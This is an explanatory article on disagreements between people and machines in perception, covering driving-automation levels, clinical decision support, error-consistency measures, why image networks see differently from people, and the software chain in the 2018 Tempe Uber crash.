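# Human-machine disagreement about perception in driving automation and clinical decision support

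## What counts as a disagreement between a person and a machine

A car that steers and brakes for itself assesses the road while the driver does, and a program that helps with diagnosis assesses a patient while the doctor does. In both cases, the person and the system can reach conflicting judgments. Engineers, psychologists and medical researchers all study such conflicts, but they share little vocabulary. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, searched for empirical studies of people working with AI in fields such as transport and healthcare. Only 13 of 481 search results met their criteria, and the literature had no single term for the interaction.

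In one invented case, a car is steering itself along a motorway at dusk while its driver watches the road. The driver sees a grey trailer standing across the lane ahead, but the car's software registers the lane as empty and holds the car's speed. In another invented case, a hospital program marks a spot on a chest X-ray as a possible tumour, but the radiologist sees a rib crossing a blood vessel there.

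### Readings and errors

A reading is a person's judgement or a system's output about what is present, such as an object on the road, a finding on a scan, or a diagnosis. A person and a system disagree when their readings of the same situation are incompatible, or would be if both had assessed it. The reference standard is the test or panel judgement used to decide which reading was right, such as a biopsy or later follow-up.

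*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary published by the engineering body SAE International, defines monitoring the driving environment as detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events in real time, and preparing a response. Either a person or an automated routine can do this. A camera system that labels part of an image "pedestrian", and brakes because of the label, perceives a pedestrian in this functional sense. The study of conflicts between people and such systems can leave open whether the systems have beliefs. It is enough that some state of the system stands for something in the world, guides an action or a message, and can be wrong.

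Silence is harder to interpret, because an unmarked scan may mean that the program examined the image and found nothing, or that it wasn't built to look for that disease. SAE International notes that driver-support features cannot recognise some events, so silence in a car is ambiguous too. Whatever the reason for the silence, it has the same effect as a report that nothing is there, because the car drives on and the clinician may take the unmarked scan as reassurance.

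A disagreement between a person and a machine does not show which of them is wrong. If a radiologist sees a rib where a program sees an early cancer, either could be right. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong if they disagree, and both or neither if they agree. When there are more than two possible answers, they can disagree and both be wrong, as when a driver mistakes a road worker kneeling on the verge for a deer and the car's software labels the worker a cyclist. The reference standard used to judge them can also be wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on testing image-reading software, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), asks manufacturers to account for uncertainty in the standard when they analyse their results.

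A person and a machine can agree on something false, with fatal results. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S running Autopilot failed to brake for a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes Tesla's first statement, which said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. If the driver looked at the trailer and saw only sky, both failed to detect it, and they agreed. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Autopilot's design allowed drivers to disengage from driving for long periods. If the driver never looked but would have seen the trailer by looking, the two disagreed without the driver knowing it. Getting drivers to look up helps in the second case but not in the first, which calls for a sensor that can detect what human eyes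 miss.

A disagreement is unnoticed when the person is unaware of it, either because they are not looking or because the system does not show its reading. The radiologist in the invented case notices at once because the program has drawn its reading on the image. The motorway driver can see the trailer, but unless the car displays what it has detected, they cannot tell that the software has missed it until the expected braking does not come. By then, much of the distance available for stopping is gone.

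### Five forms of disagreement

The content of the conflict varies too, and five forms cover most cases on the road and in the clinic.

1. The machine omits what is there. The car's software has no trailer in its lane.
2. The machine reports what is not there. A car brakes for a shadow, or a program marks a tumour in healthy lung.
3. Person and machine classify the same thing differently. SAE International gives the example of a driverless car that stops for an object apparently too large to drive over. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.
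4. They agree on the thing but differ on what it will do or what it means. A car and its driver may both detect a pedestrian at the kerb, and only the driver expects the pedestrian to step out. For a clinical case, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, describe marathon runners whose resting heart rates fall below the alarm thresholds of many hospitals. The monitor measures the pulse correctly and keeps sounding; a nurse who knows the patient reads the same number as fitness.
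5. They differ on whether the system can cope at all. A driver may want to look away from the road just as the car detects fading lane markings and needs more of the driver's attention. The reverse also happens. Vanderhaegen and Carsten (2017), in *Can dissonance engineering improve risk analysis of human–machine systems?*, warn that a distrustful driver might grab control in the middle of a time-critical manoeuvre and cause a crash that the car would have avoided alone.

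We can class a disagreement as an omission or a false report only in hindsight. When a program marks a spot where the radiologist sees no tumour, the program may have reported a tumour that isn't there, or the radiologist may have missed one. A biopsy settles this later, but clinicians usually have to make a decision about the patient before then.

### What the person has to do at each level of driving automation

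Who should notice a conflict depends on how the designers have divided the work. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels and calls systems at Levels 3 to 5, which do the whole driving task while engaged, "automated driving systems".

| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drive |
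| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise the system |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road, supervise and correct |
| 3, conditional automation | Does the whole driving task under set conditions | Be ready to take over on request, or after an evident failure |
| 4, high automation | Does the whole task under set conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop | Nothing, as a passenger |
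| 5, full automation | The same, wherever a human driver could manage | Nothing, as a passenger |

Automatic emergency braking on its own counts as Level 0 because it acts only for a moment. Levels apply to the feature in use, so one car can offer a Level 2 feature on one road and a Level 3 feature on another. They also describe the person's assigned role, not their behavior, so a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still responsible for watching it. We can therefore use the level to identify who should catch a disagreement, but finding out whether they will requires empirical study.

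At Level 2, the driver's own perception of the road is the safeguard, so the driver must keep watching it. Level 3 requires only what SAE International calls receptivity, which it illustrates with a fire alarm that a person can notice without monitoring it. The Level 3 user may look away from the road but must respond when the system issues a request to intervene. The system issues that request when it detects a fault in itself or detects that it is about to leave the conditions it was built for. If it misses a trailer while every component is working, it detects neither of these and issues no request.

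At Levels 4 and 5, nobody in the vehicle is responsible for checking the system's perception. A passenger may ask the system to disengage, and the system may delay doing so. Some driverless vehicles can request remote assistance, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere, while they continue to drive themselves. A remote driver, by contrast, has the authority to overrule the system's steering and speed.

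### Kinds of clinical decision support

Medicine has no such scale. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians a finding, risk score, alert or recommendation about a patient, and the clinician's role depends on the kind of tool.

Detection software marks places on an image that may be abnormal. FDA distinguishes two ways of using it. In second reading, the clinician interprets the image alone before seeing the marks, so there is an independent judgement to compare with the machine's and any conflict is visible. In concurrent reading, the marks are available throughout. They may have shaped the clinician's view from the start, and nobody can say afterwards what the unaided reading would have been. Other software characterises a lesion that someone has already found. According to RAPS's regulatory guide *From X-Rays to AI*, the first such tool intended as a second reader for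 breast MRI obtained FDA authorisation in July 2017. Most FDA-authorised computer-aided detection and diagnosis devices support a decision and leave the primary diagnosis to the clinician.

Triage software changes the order in which clinicians look at images. FDA (2020) wrote this class into federal regulations, in text that FindLaw reproduces. Under those rules, the software notifies clinicians that a time-sensitive image is waiting, but it may not point to a location in the image or remove any case from the queue. Ordinary care remains the default for every patient, so a case the software misses should be delayed but still examined. Because the software may not mark a location, a radiologist who disagrees with a flag after finding nothing in the scan has no particular spot to check again.

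A hospital's record system might interrupt a clinician to warn that two drugs interact, or that a patient about to receive the heart drug digoxin has low potassium. The clinician then has to decide whether the warning applies to this patient. Often the clinician accepts the fact in the alert and disputes only its relevance.

In a chatbot consultation, the clinician describes a case in words and gets back possible diagnoses or advice. The closest match in US guidance is an example in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), where software lists candidate diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, or gives one if the alternatives are highly improbable. The clinician must review, revise and finalise the output. The chatbot responds to the clinician's description, but the clinician is with the patient, so the two can reach different diagnoses because the description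 left something out. This is a weaker kind of conflict than two different readings of one X-ray. Patients also consult chatbots. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists consumer-facing tools and AI among the subjects the guidance does not address. FDA says that software advising patients or caregivers meets the definition of a medical device, but leaves the details to its other policies.

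US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and rely on their own judgement. Software that analyses medical images never qualifies. In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions does not qualify either, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review. The agency connects this with automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what the system does not flag.

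### Counting errors

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a reader, human or machine, does against the reference standard. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result among patients who have the disease, and specificity is the probability of a negative result among patients who do not.

| | Cancer present | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the scan | 8 | 99 | 107 |
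| Program does not flag it | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The program's sensitivity is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and its specificity is 891 out of 990, or 90%. The 99 false alarms make up 10% of the scans without cancer but about 93% of the flags, so a radiologist using the program will find most of its flags mistaken even though it classifies about 90% of all scans correctly.

These figures do not show how often two readers will disagree. Suppose the radiologist also scores 80% and 90%. If both readers miss the same two cancers and raise the same 99 false alarms, they never disagree, so no conflict draws attention to their 101 shared errors. If their errors never coincide, they disagree on 202 scans (four cancers and 198 healthy cases), and one of them is right on each of these. A second opinion is far more useful when the errors do not coincide, but the accuracy scores are the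 same in both situations.

Many programs compute a score and raise a flag only if it exceeds a threshold. In cancer screening, lowering the threshold catches more cancers but produces more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Changing the threshold can therefore create or remove a disagreement between the program and a person.

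Driving does not fit the table well, because an empty road does not divide into a countable number of "healthy" cases. Radiology has a milder version of this problem when one image can carry several marks. For such images, FDA accepts a variant of the curve that plots sensitivity against the number of false marks per set of images. The natural counterpart for a car would be false alarms per mile or per hour.

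### Process models and dissonance

Error counts measure how often readings fail, but not how a failed reading leads to harm. Systems safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in whole systems of people and machines, addresses this with the concept of a process model, which is the picture of the situation on which a controller (a driver, clinician or program) acts. Dobbe, drawing on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, lists four conditions for control. The controller must have a goal, including the safety limits it must respect, be able to affect the situation, be able to observe it, and have a model of it. Leveson argues that accidents often occur when the controller's model does not match the actual process. The controller then does something unsafe, fails to do something necessary, acts at the wrong time, or continues an action for too long or stops it too soon.

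In the motorway case, the car's model contains an empty lane, so the car fails to brake. The driver's model of the road is correct. But Dobbe adds that a human controller also needs a model of how the automation behaves. The driver may wrongly assume that the car has detected the trailer too, and can therefore act late despite reading the road correctly. Disputes about whether the system can cope concern this second model. Engineers have built a formal method of hazard analysis on these ideas.

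Vanderhaegen and Carsten use "dissonance" for any conflict between pieces of knowledge, whether within one person, between people, or between a person and a machine. The term comes from Leon Festinger's psychological work in the 1950s on the discomfort of holding contradictory ideas. They classify dissonances by the number of accounts of what should happen. With several accounts, there can be a conflict of perception, where two observers see the same object differently, or an "automation surprise", where the user and the system have conflicting intentions. Dissonance can also occur with a single account, as when an expert absorbed in a task does not hear an alarm that is working properly.

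The dissonance account is more useful for understanding what people do once they notice a contradiction. Vanderhaegen and Carsten imagine a worker who reaches into a running rotary press and hears from a colleague that this is dangerous. The worker can reject the claim as unproven, accept it but claim to like risk, put the chance of an accident at one in a billion, or stop reaching into the press. Only the last response changes the original belief. A radiologist has much the same options when software puts an unwelcome mark on a scan. The paper is conceptual, however, and contains no measurements of how often people choose each response. Its category of dissonance is also very wide, and includes emotional strain at work and lucky discoveries as well as conflicts of perception.

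That broad definition does cover conflicts that a comparison of readings would miss. In one of the paper's examples, a car on cruise control begins to aquaplane, its tyres riding on a film of water. The driver knows not to accelerate, but the cruise control will increase engine speed if the car has dropped below the set speed. The driver also knows not to press the brake, even though that would switch the system off. The driver and the cruise control can agree exactly on the car's speed, and the danger comes from how each would respond to it.

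## Why image-recognition models see differently from people

Many disagreements between people and software about what is on the road or in a scan start with how the software interprets the image. Most image-recognition software today is a neural network, a long chain of calculations whose numerical settings are learned from examples instead of set by hand-written rules. Training adjusts these settings to produce correct answers, but the network can produce them without using the cues that a driver or radiologist would use.

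### From pixels to a label

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the strengths of red, green and blue. In a convolutional network, the classic design, the first layer multiplies the numbers in each small patch by a set of weights and adds up the results. Some of these sums are high where the patch contains an edge, others where it contains stripes. The next layer does the same with those sums, and so on through many layers. The last layer scores each label on a list the designers fixed in advance, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A network that detects objects also outputs the coordinates of boxes around them, with scores for each box.

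The weights usually start out random. In training, the network processes an image that already has a correct label, and an algorithm computes a penalty, which is larger the lower the probability the network gives that label. The algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the penalty, and repeats this over a huge number of images. The penalty depends only on the network's answer, so if wheels, a helmet and a strip of cycle lane all tend to accompany the label "cyclist" in the training images, relying on any of them will reduce it. A person knows that the cycle lane is not part of the cyclist, but the training procedure doesn't give the network that information.

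The fixed list of labels also causes problems. Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, argue that road users belong to classes more because of what they are doing than how they look. A cyclist is someone riding a wheeled vehicle under their own power. Most cyclists look similar, so a network can learn their usual appearance, but it will miss some unusual-looking cyclists and accept some things that only look like cyclists. In their example, a person is walking beside a bicycle, and the network gives "cyclist" a probability of 0.55, "pedestrian" 0.40 and "car" 0.05. If the software passes on only the top label, it discards the label a driver would choose, and the car treats the pedestrian as a cyclist.

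Salay and Czarnecki propose giving the car the smallest set of labels whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%, and having it choose an action that is safe for all of them. Here the set is cyclist and pedestrian. The method requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that labels scored at 0.55 are right 55% of the time, and sometimes no single action is safe for every label. They also argue, without experimental evidence, that a network trained on images alone can never classify such objects perfectly. This argument applies less clearly to newer models that learn from text as well as images.

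Thresholds discard information in a similar way. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 reports a pedestrian scored at 0.51 and drops one scored at 0.49, though the two calculations are nearly the same. A driver in doubt can look again, but the rest of the car's software may receive nothing about the second pedestrian unless the designers have the detector pass low scores along for vehicle tracking and prediction.

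### Shortcuts and texture

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training images but has no dependable connection to what the label describes. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) describes two medical cases. A skin-cancer classifier with European approval as a medical device had learned to associate surgeons' markings on the skin with melanoma, and its false positive rate rose by 40% in an external validation. A pneumonia classifier had exploited differences between hospitals in how common pneumonia was. Any trace in an X-ray of where it was taken then helps to predict the disease, whatever the lungs look like. Testing on more images from the same hospitals would not expose the shortcut, because it works there too.

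Vision-language models, which take an image together with text, can use a different shortcut by answering from the text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes tests in which ten models gave answers that matched the text when it contradicted the image. If a clinician uploads a scan with a mistaken description, the model may therefore repeat the mistake, and the clinician may take it for a second opinion.

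Convolutional networks tend to rely on fine surface texture, while people rely more on overall shape. The difference seldom shows in clear photographs, where an elephant normally has both the outline and the skin of an elephant. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) looked for it in distorted images, grouped by how much each distortion lowered human accuracy. They compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, a later design that relates patches from all over the image to one another. Under mild distortion, the convolutional networks made errors more like those of people. The transformers did so under severe distortion, where the convolutional networks' errors bore almost no resemblance to human ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that texture and shape still indicate the same answer when an image is only slightly degraded. If so, a model that agrees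 with people in clear conditions may disagree with them in bad conditions, when a driver would most like to know what the car has detected.

### Radiologists and networks on blurred mammograms

Makino and colleagues tested whether radiologists and networks use the same detail in breast screening. The low frequencies in an image are broad, gradual changes in brightness, and the high frequencies are fine detail such as specks and sharp edges. A low-pass filter weakens the high frequencies, which blurs the image. The team prepared 720 screening exams at nine levels of filtering, from none to severe. Ten radiologists each read every exam once, at a randomly chosen level, and judged whether each breast contained cancer. The team ran five networks on every exam at all nine levels.

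The researchers then used a statistical model to separate the effect of blurring from the difficulty of the case and the habits of the individual reader. They compared radiologists' performance on blurred images with their own performance on unfiltered ones, and did the same for the networks, because it would have been hard to compare radiologists and networks directly in a fair way. They looked at how readily each predicted cancer and how well the predictions separated malignant from other cases.

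The effect of blurring depended on the kind of lesion. Blurring microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks, worsened the performance of both radiologists and networks, so the experiment could not settle whether the two use different features for these lesions. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks less likely to predict cancer and worse at telling malignant cases from the rest. Pooling the two kinds of lesion hid this difference entirely.

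Seven radiologists also outlined up to three of the most suspicious regions per image in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside those regions damaged the networks' predictions about as much as blurring the whole image. Makino and colleagues concluded that the networks used fine detail that radiologists ignore, much of it in places they do not find suspicious.

When the researchers trained new networks on blurred images, these distinguished malignant soft tissue lesions about as well as the original networks had. The networks could evidently work without the fine detail, but ordinary training had not required them to.

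This experiment used an earlier generation of networks, and only 62 of its 1,440 breasts had cancer. In a 2020 preprint of the same title, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues had called the extra detail that networks used in soft tissue spurious and claimed a difference for microcalcifications too. The published version dropped the second claim. Later work also makes it harder to dismiss fine detail as noise. *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms* reversed the manipulation by asking radiologists for their overall impression of mammograms without the lowest frequencies. On images taken years before any visible cancer, the mildest filter raised their d′, a measure of how well a reader tells two groups apart, by 0.646. A cue that radiologists normally ignore can therefore carry information about cancer, although nobody has shown that Makino's networks were using the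 same signal.

### Findings that a narrow instruction leaves out

A general-purpose model's reading of an image also depends on what the user asks for. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, compares this with inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one task miss something else in plain view. In a 2013 experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest CT for lung nodules did not report an image of a gorilla the experimenters had inserted into the scan.

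Shin's main test used written descriptions instead of images. Each of 64 radiology scenarios combined a lung nodule with a dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest compresses the lungs and heart. Four models received every scenario with three different instructions, and two language models judged whether each response mentioned the dangerous finding.

| Model | Asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule | Told to report only the nodule | Asked for all significant findings |
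|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% |

The last column shows that the models could report the finding, but under the narrower instructions they often did not. The zeros are unsurprising, since that instruction forbade mentioning anything else. The work-up results are more troubling, because a doctor could easily ask for a work-up without meaning to exclude a life-threatening emergency. In a repeat of the work-up condition, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini completed the work-up but left out the dangerous finding in 69% to 75% of scenarios, so they would have scored highly on a test that graded only the work-up.

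Stronger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5 left out the finding in every valid response to both narrow instructions, although only nine work-up scenarios gave a usable comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, so the omission isn't inevitable. In 36 written driving scenarios, the first four models were told to report on the vehicle ahead but still mentioned a second hazard 58% to 97% of the time. Shin attributes the smaller effect to more conspicuous hazards, such as a child entering the road.

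In a separate test using images, Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto 12 chest pictures and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but mentioned it 96% of the time when asked to describe everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it 54% of the time while counting and 88% of the time when asked to describe everything.

One remedy worked well in a small test. Shin gave a second model the narrow report and the original description and asked it to look for omissions. The second model identified the missing finding in all 24 scenarios. It also raised a false alert in three of 24 scenarios that contained no second danger.

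The study shows that such omissions happen, but it provides little evidence of how often they happen in a hospital or a car. Its scenarios came from templates, its pasted shapes look nothing like disease, and language models did the judging, which Shin only spot-checked. The 12 pictures included two duplicates and two that were not X-rays, though removing them did not change the direction of any result. In a pilot on real chest X-rays, a model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open-ended question but omitted it when counting ribs. The judges disagreed too often for Shin to quantify the effect.

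### Measuring whether people and models make the same mistakes

To capture the overlap in errors that accuracy scores leave out, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which is how far two observers are right and wrong on the same cases, beyond what their accuracies alone predict. It uses a standard statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ):

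κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

expected = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Here p1 and p2 are the two accuracies, and "observed" is the share of cases on which both observers are right or both are wrong. "Expected" is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same cases, 0 means that their errors overlap as much as they would by chance, and a negative value means that they overlap less than that.

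Suppose a radiologist and a program are each 90% accurate. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of scans and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would be right or wrong together on 82%. If they are actually right or wrong together on 86%, their error consistency (κ) is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for two equally accurate observers as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, about 22% here, to produce the same overlap while answering independently the rest of the time.

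A low κ makes it easier for one observer to catch the other's errors. Out of 100 scans, the radiologist and the program are both wrong on three, and each is wrong alone on seven, so the radiologist is right on seven of the ten scans the program gets wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the radiologist would be right on nine of the ten, and with a κ of 1, on none. But someone still has to work out who is right on the 14 scans where only one of them is, and the program is right on half of those. A low κ also means that the radiologist's sense of which scans are difficult is a poor guide to where the program will fail. Likewise, a driver may relax on a stretch of road that looks easy but where the automation fails.

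Klein and colleagues also explain how κ can mislead. Two observers with very different accuracies cannot have a high κ, and if exactly one of them is perfect, κ is zero whatever the other does. The measure is also noisy, and they recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer on images hard enough to lower accuracy to about 75%.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to sixteen convolutional networks and to people who saw each image for a fifth of a second. The images were silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. The networks' errors overlapped with one another more than people's did, while κ between networks and people was close to zero on two of the three sets. A second network of the same kind would therefore have been a worse check on the first than a person would. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later comparison of 52 models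 and still found a gap between humans and machines, but the data could not support many of the finer rankings of which model was most human-like.

### How closely current models match people

Newer models come closer to matching human responses. *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models on heavily distorted images. Xu and colleagues found that vision-language models were the most consistently human-like of the families they tested, though no model's agreement with people came close to the agreement among people.

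The most careful recent comparison, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), put 960 questions about images to 153 people and 20 models, with two possible answers to each question in the main test. The highest agreement between a model and the majority human answer was a κ of about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others when people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, against 81.0% for people under those conditions. Part of its disagreement with people may come from making fewer errors.

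People's accuracy depended heavily on how they viewed the image. They were only 66.9% accurate when they saw it for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people under those conditions, but only six beat people who could search the image for as long as they liked. Anyone claiming that a model sees better than people therefore needs to specify which people, because a driver glancing up from a phone and a radiologist zooming in on a scan set very different standards.

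Other studies test whether models and people agree on which images look alike. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), embedding models, which turn each image into a list of numbers so that software can compare them, agreed with human comparisons 58.5% to 63.5% of the time. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that six vision models generally matched people less well on broad similarities between kinds of things than on fine visual similarities. Such scores have a built-in limit because human judgements of similarity change with context, as *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) points out.

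A model can make fewer errors and still not use an image the way people do. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that every type of error declined over a decade of models that describe scenes, but the newest models still sometimes relied on different parts of the picture than people did.

### Training models to match people

Engineers can try to train a network to use human cues if ordinary training does not reward using them. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) summarises several attempts. A 2022 method called the neural harmonizer trains a network simultaneously on both correct labels and records of which parts of an image people found informative. Another, gLocal, adjusts a network's internal representation so that images people judge similar are close together. Crude versions of that adjustment make a network worse at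 its tasks, but gLocal maintained or slightly improved performance. Models adjusted with a third method, DreamSim, got better at counting and outlining objects.

Some methods train models on human attention or similarity judgements. In *HumanDec*, Hou (2026) instead used people's answers, including their mistakes, to fine-tune four small vision-language models on images that people had sorted into 16 categories. In one version, the training target for each image was the spread of people's answers, so if a quarter of them called a blurred bear a dog, the model was trained to give "dog" a probability of one quarter. In the other version, the target was the correct label.

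Training on human answers made the models better at predicting people's choices under a type of distortion absent from their training. However, error consistency clearly improved in only 19 of 36 comparisons, and accuracy was more often higher with correct labels. In a separate experiment with different people and images, models trained on correct labels usually predicted human choices better overall. The models trained on human answers kept one advantage in that experiment, which was that when a person made a mistake, they picked the same wrong answer 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often. This effect was real but small, and the models were far smaller than the leading ones.

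A closer match between models and people isn't obviously desirable. Xu and colleagues argue that a model with human-like errors is more predictable, and so easier to trust. But a car that failed exactly where its driver fails would not help when the driver misses a white trailer against a bright sky. Kang and colleagues found that every model they tested correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that the human majority got wrong. For the stronger models, most of these questions came from sets of realistic or high-resolution images, where people may have been unable to make out small targets on a fixed-size screen without zooming. A machine that picks up such details is a useful second reader because it can catch what the first reader misses.

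The benefit depends on the machine's accuracy and on the rules for combining the two readings. Random guesses will also have a κ of about zero with any radiologist's readings, and so may the output of a classifier that responds to ink on the skin. Both produce different errors from a doctor's without giving the doctor any useful information.

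## How a vehicle builds its picture of the road, and where it goes wrong

A car's software has to recognise the objects around it and work out how far away each one is, how fast it is moving, whether it is the same object as a moment ago, and where it will go next. Most automated vehicles have split this work among a chain of programs, each of which simplifies what it receives and passes the result on. Later programs usually cannot recover what earlier ones discarded, so a car can treat its lane as clear even though its sensors picked up a person in it.

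### From sensor signals to a decision

A vehicle's picture of the road starts with its sensors. Cameras capture colour and fine detail, but glare, darkness and fog degrade their images, and a single camera does not measure distance directly. Radar measures distance by timing the echoes of radio waves. The shift in the echoes' frequency also shows how fast an object is approaching, but radar outlines shapes poorly. Lidar times pulses of laser light to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. It works in the dark, but the points thin out with distance, and the car's own body can block its view of objects close to the bumper.

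Uber fitted all three kinds of sensor to the Volvo SUV that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the software in unusual detail.

Detection software groups the raw signals into possible objects and drops the weakest, because rain, dust and reflections produce stray signals. This cut-off, like a score threshold in image recognition, can also remove a faint but real object, leaving later stages with no trace of it.

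Fusion software then merges the objects detected by the different sensors into one list. If the radar detects something where the camera detects nothing, the designers need a rule for which sensor to prefer. Uber's rule gave some sensors priority over others and favoured the most recent observation. A single list is easier to act on, but it can hide conflicts between the sensors.

Tracking links an object in one scan to the same object in the next. The software needs this link to calculate motion from positions. An object that shifts sideways by 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second is crossing the road at 1.4 metres per second, about walking pace. If the software registers the second position as a new object, it has two unrelated points and no sign that anything is crossing.

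Classification gives each object a label. Uber's software had four: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", which meant unknown. The prediction software used the label to assign the object a goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane. An "other" object got no goal, so the software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no set goal either, though the software could predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict where it would go. A human driver can see which way someone pushing a bicycle across the road is walking without first deciding how to classify them.

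Finally, planning software compares the predicted paths with the car's own and decides whether to carry on, steer or brake.

### Why software discounts stationary objects and delays braking

A car that brakes hard for nothing is also dangerous, because the driver behind may not stop in time. Designers therefore set the software to brake only when there is strong evidence of a hazard. As a result, it responds late to some real hazards, or not at all.

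Stationary objects are especially hard for radar. When a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), a stopped lorry, an overhead sign and a metal drain cover all approach it at that speed. A moving car ahead stands out because it approaches more slowly. Many automotive radars measure height poorly, so they cannot easily distinguish a sign above the lane from a lorry in it. There are also far more signs than stopped lorries, so many driver-assistance systems have discounted radar returns from stationary objects unless a camera confirms them. Stopped vehicles remain a known weakness of such systems, and both fatal 2024 crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise were collisions with stationary cars.

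The software delays braking because it checks for emergencies so often that even a low error rate would produce frequent false alarms. If it checks ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and raises a false alarm once in every 100,000 checks, the car would brake for nothing about once every three hours of driving. Waiting for five checks in a row to agree would remove most isolated errors, but it would add 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second covers 12 metres. It would not remove errors that persist, such as mistaking a shadow for an obstacle for several seconds.

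Drivers call unnecessary braking "phantom braking". In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints about the problem. By May the agency had 758 complaints. It had also opened a separate investigation into Honda's automatic emergency braking in February, after 278 complaints. In 2024 NHTSA upgraded the Honda investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall, and widened it to nearly three million vehicles.

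Complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake for nothing. Most drivers never file one, and complaint counts do not include the number of miles driven. Some drivers who complain may have missed a real hazard that the car detected. A manufacturer that relied on complaints would also hear far more about false alarms than about missed detections, because a driver notices sudden braking but may never learn that the car failed to detect a pedestrian who stayed out of its way.

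### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's SUV was driving itself at about 45 mph along a street-lit road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The SUV's operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on a phone. The table combines the software's records with the operator's actions, which NTSB investigators identified from video inside the car.

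| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | None yet | None | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No path; not in the SUV's way | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static; treated as a new object | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static; history lost | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left | Looking down |
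| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane; history lost at each change | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static; history lost | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane; history lost; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
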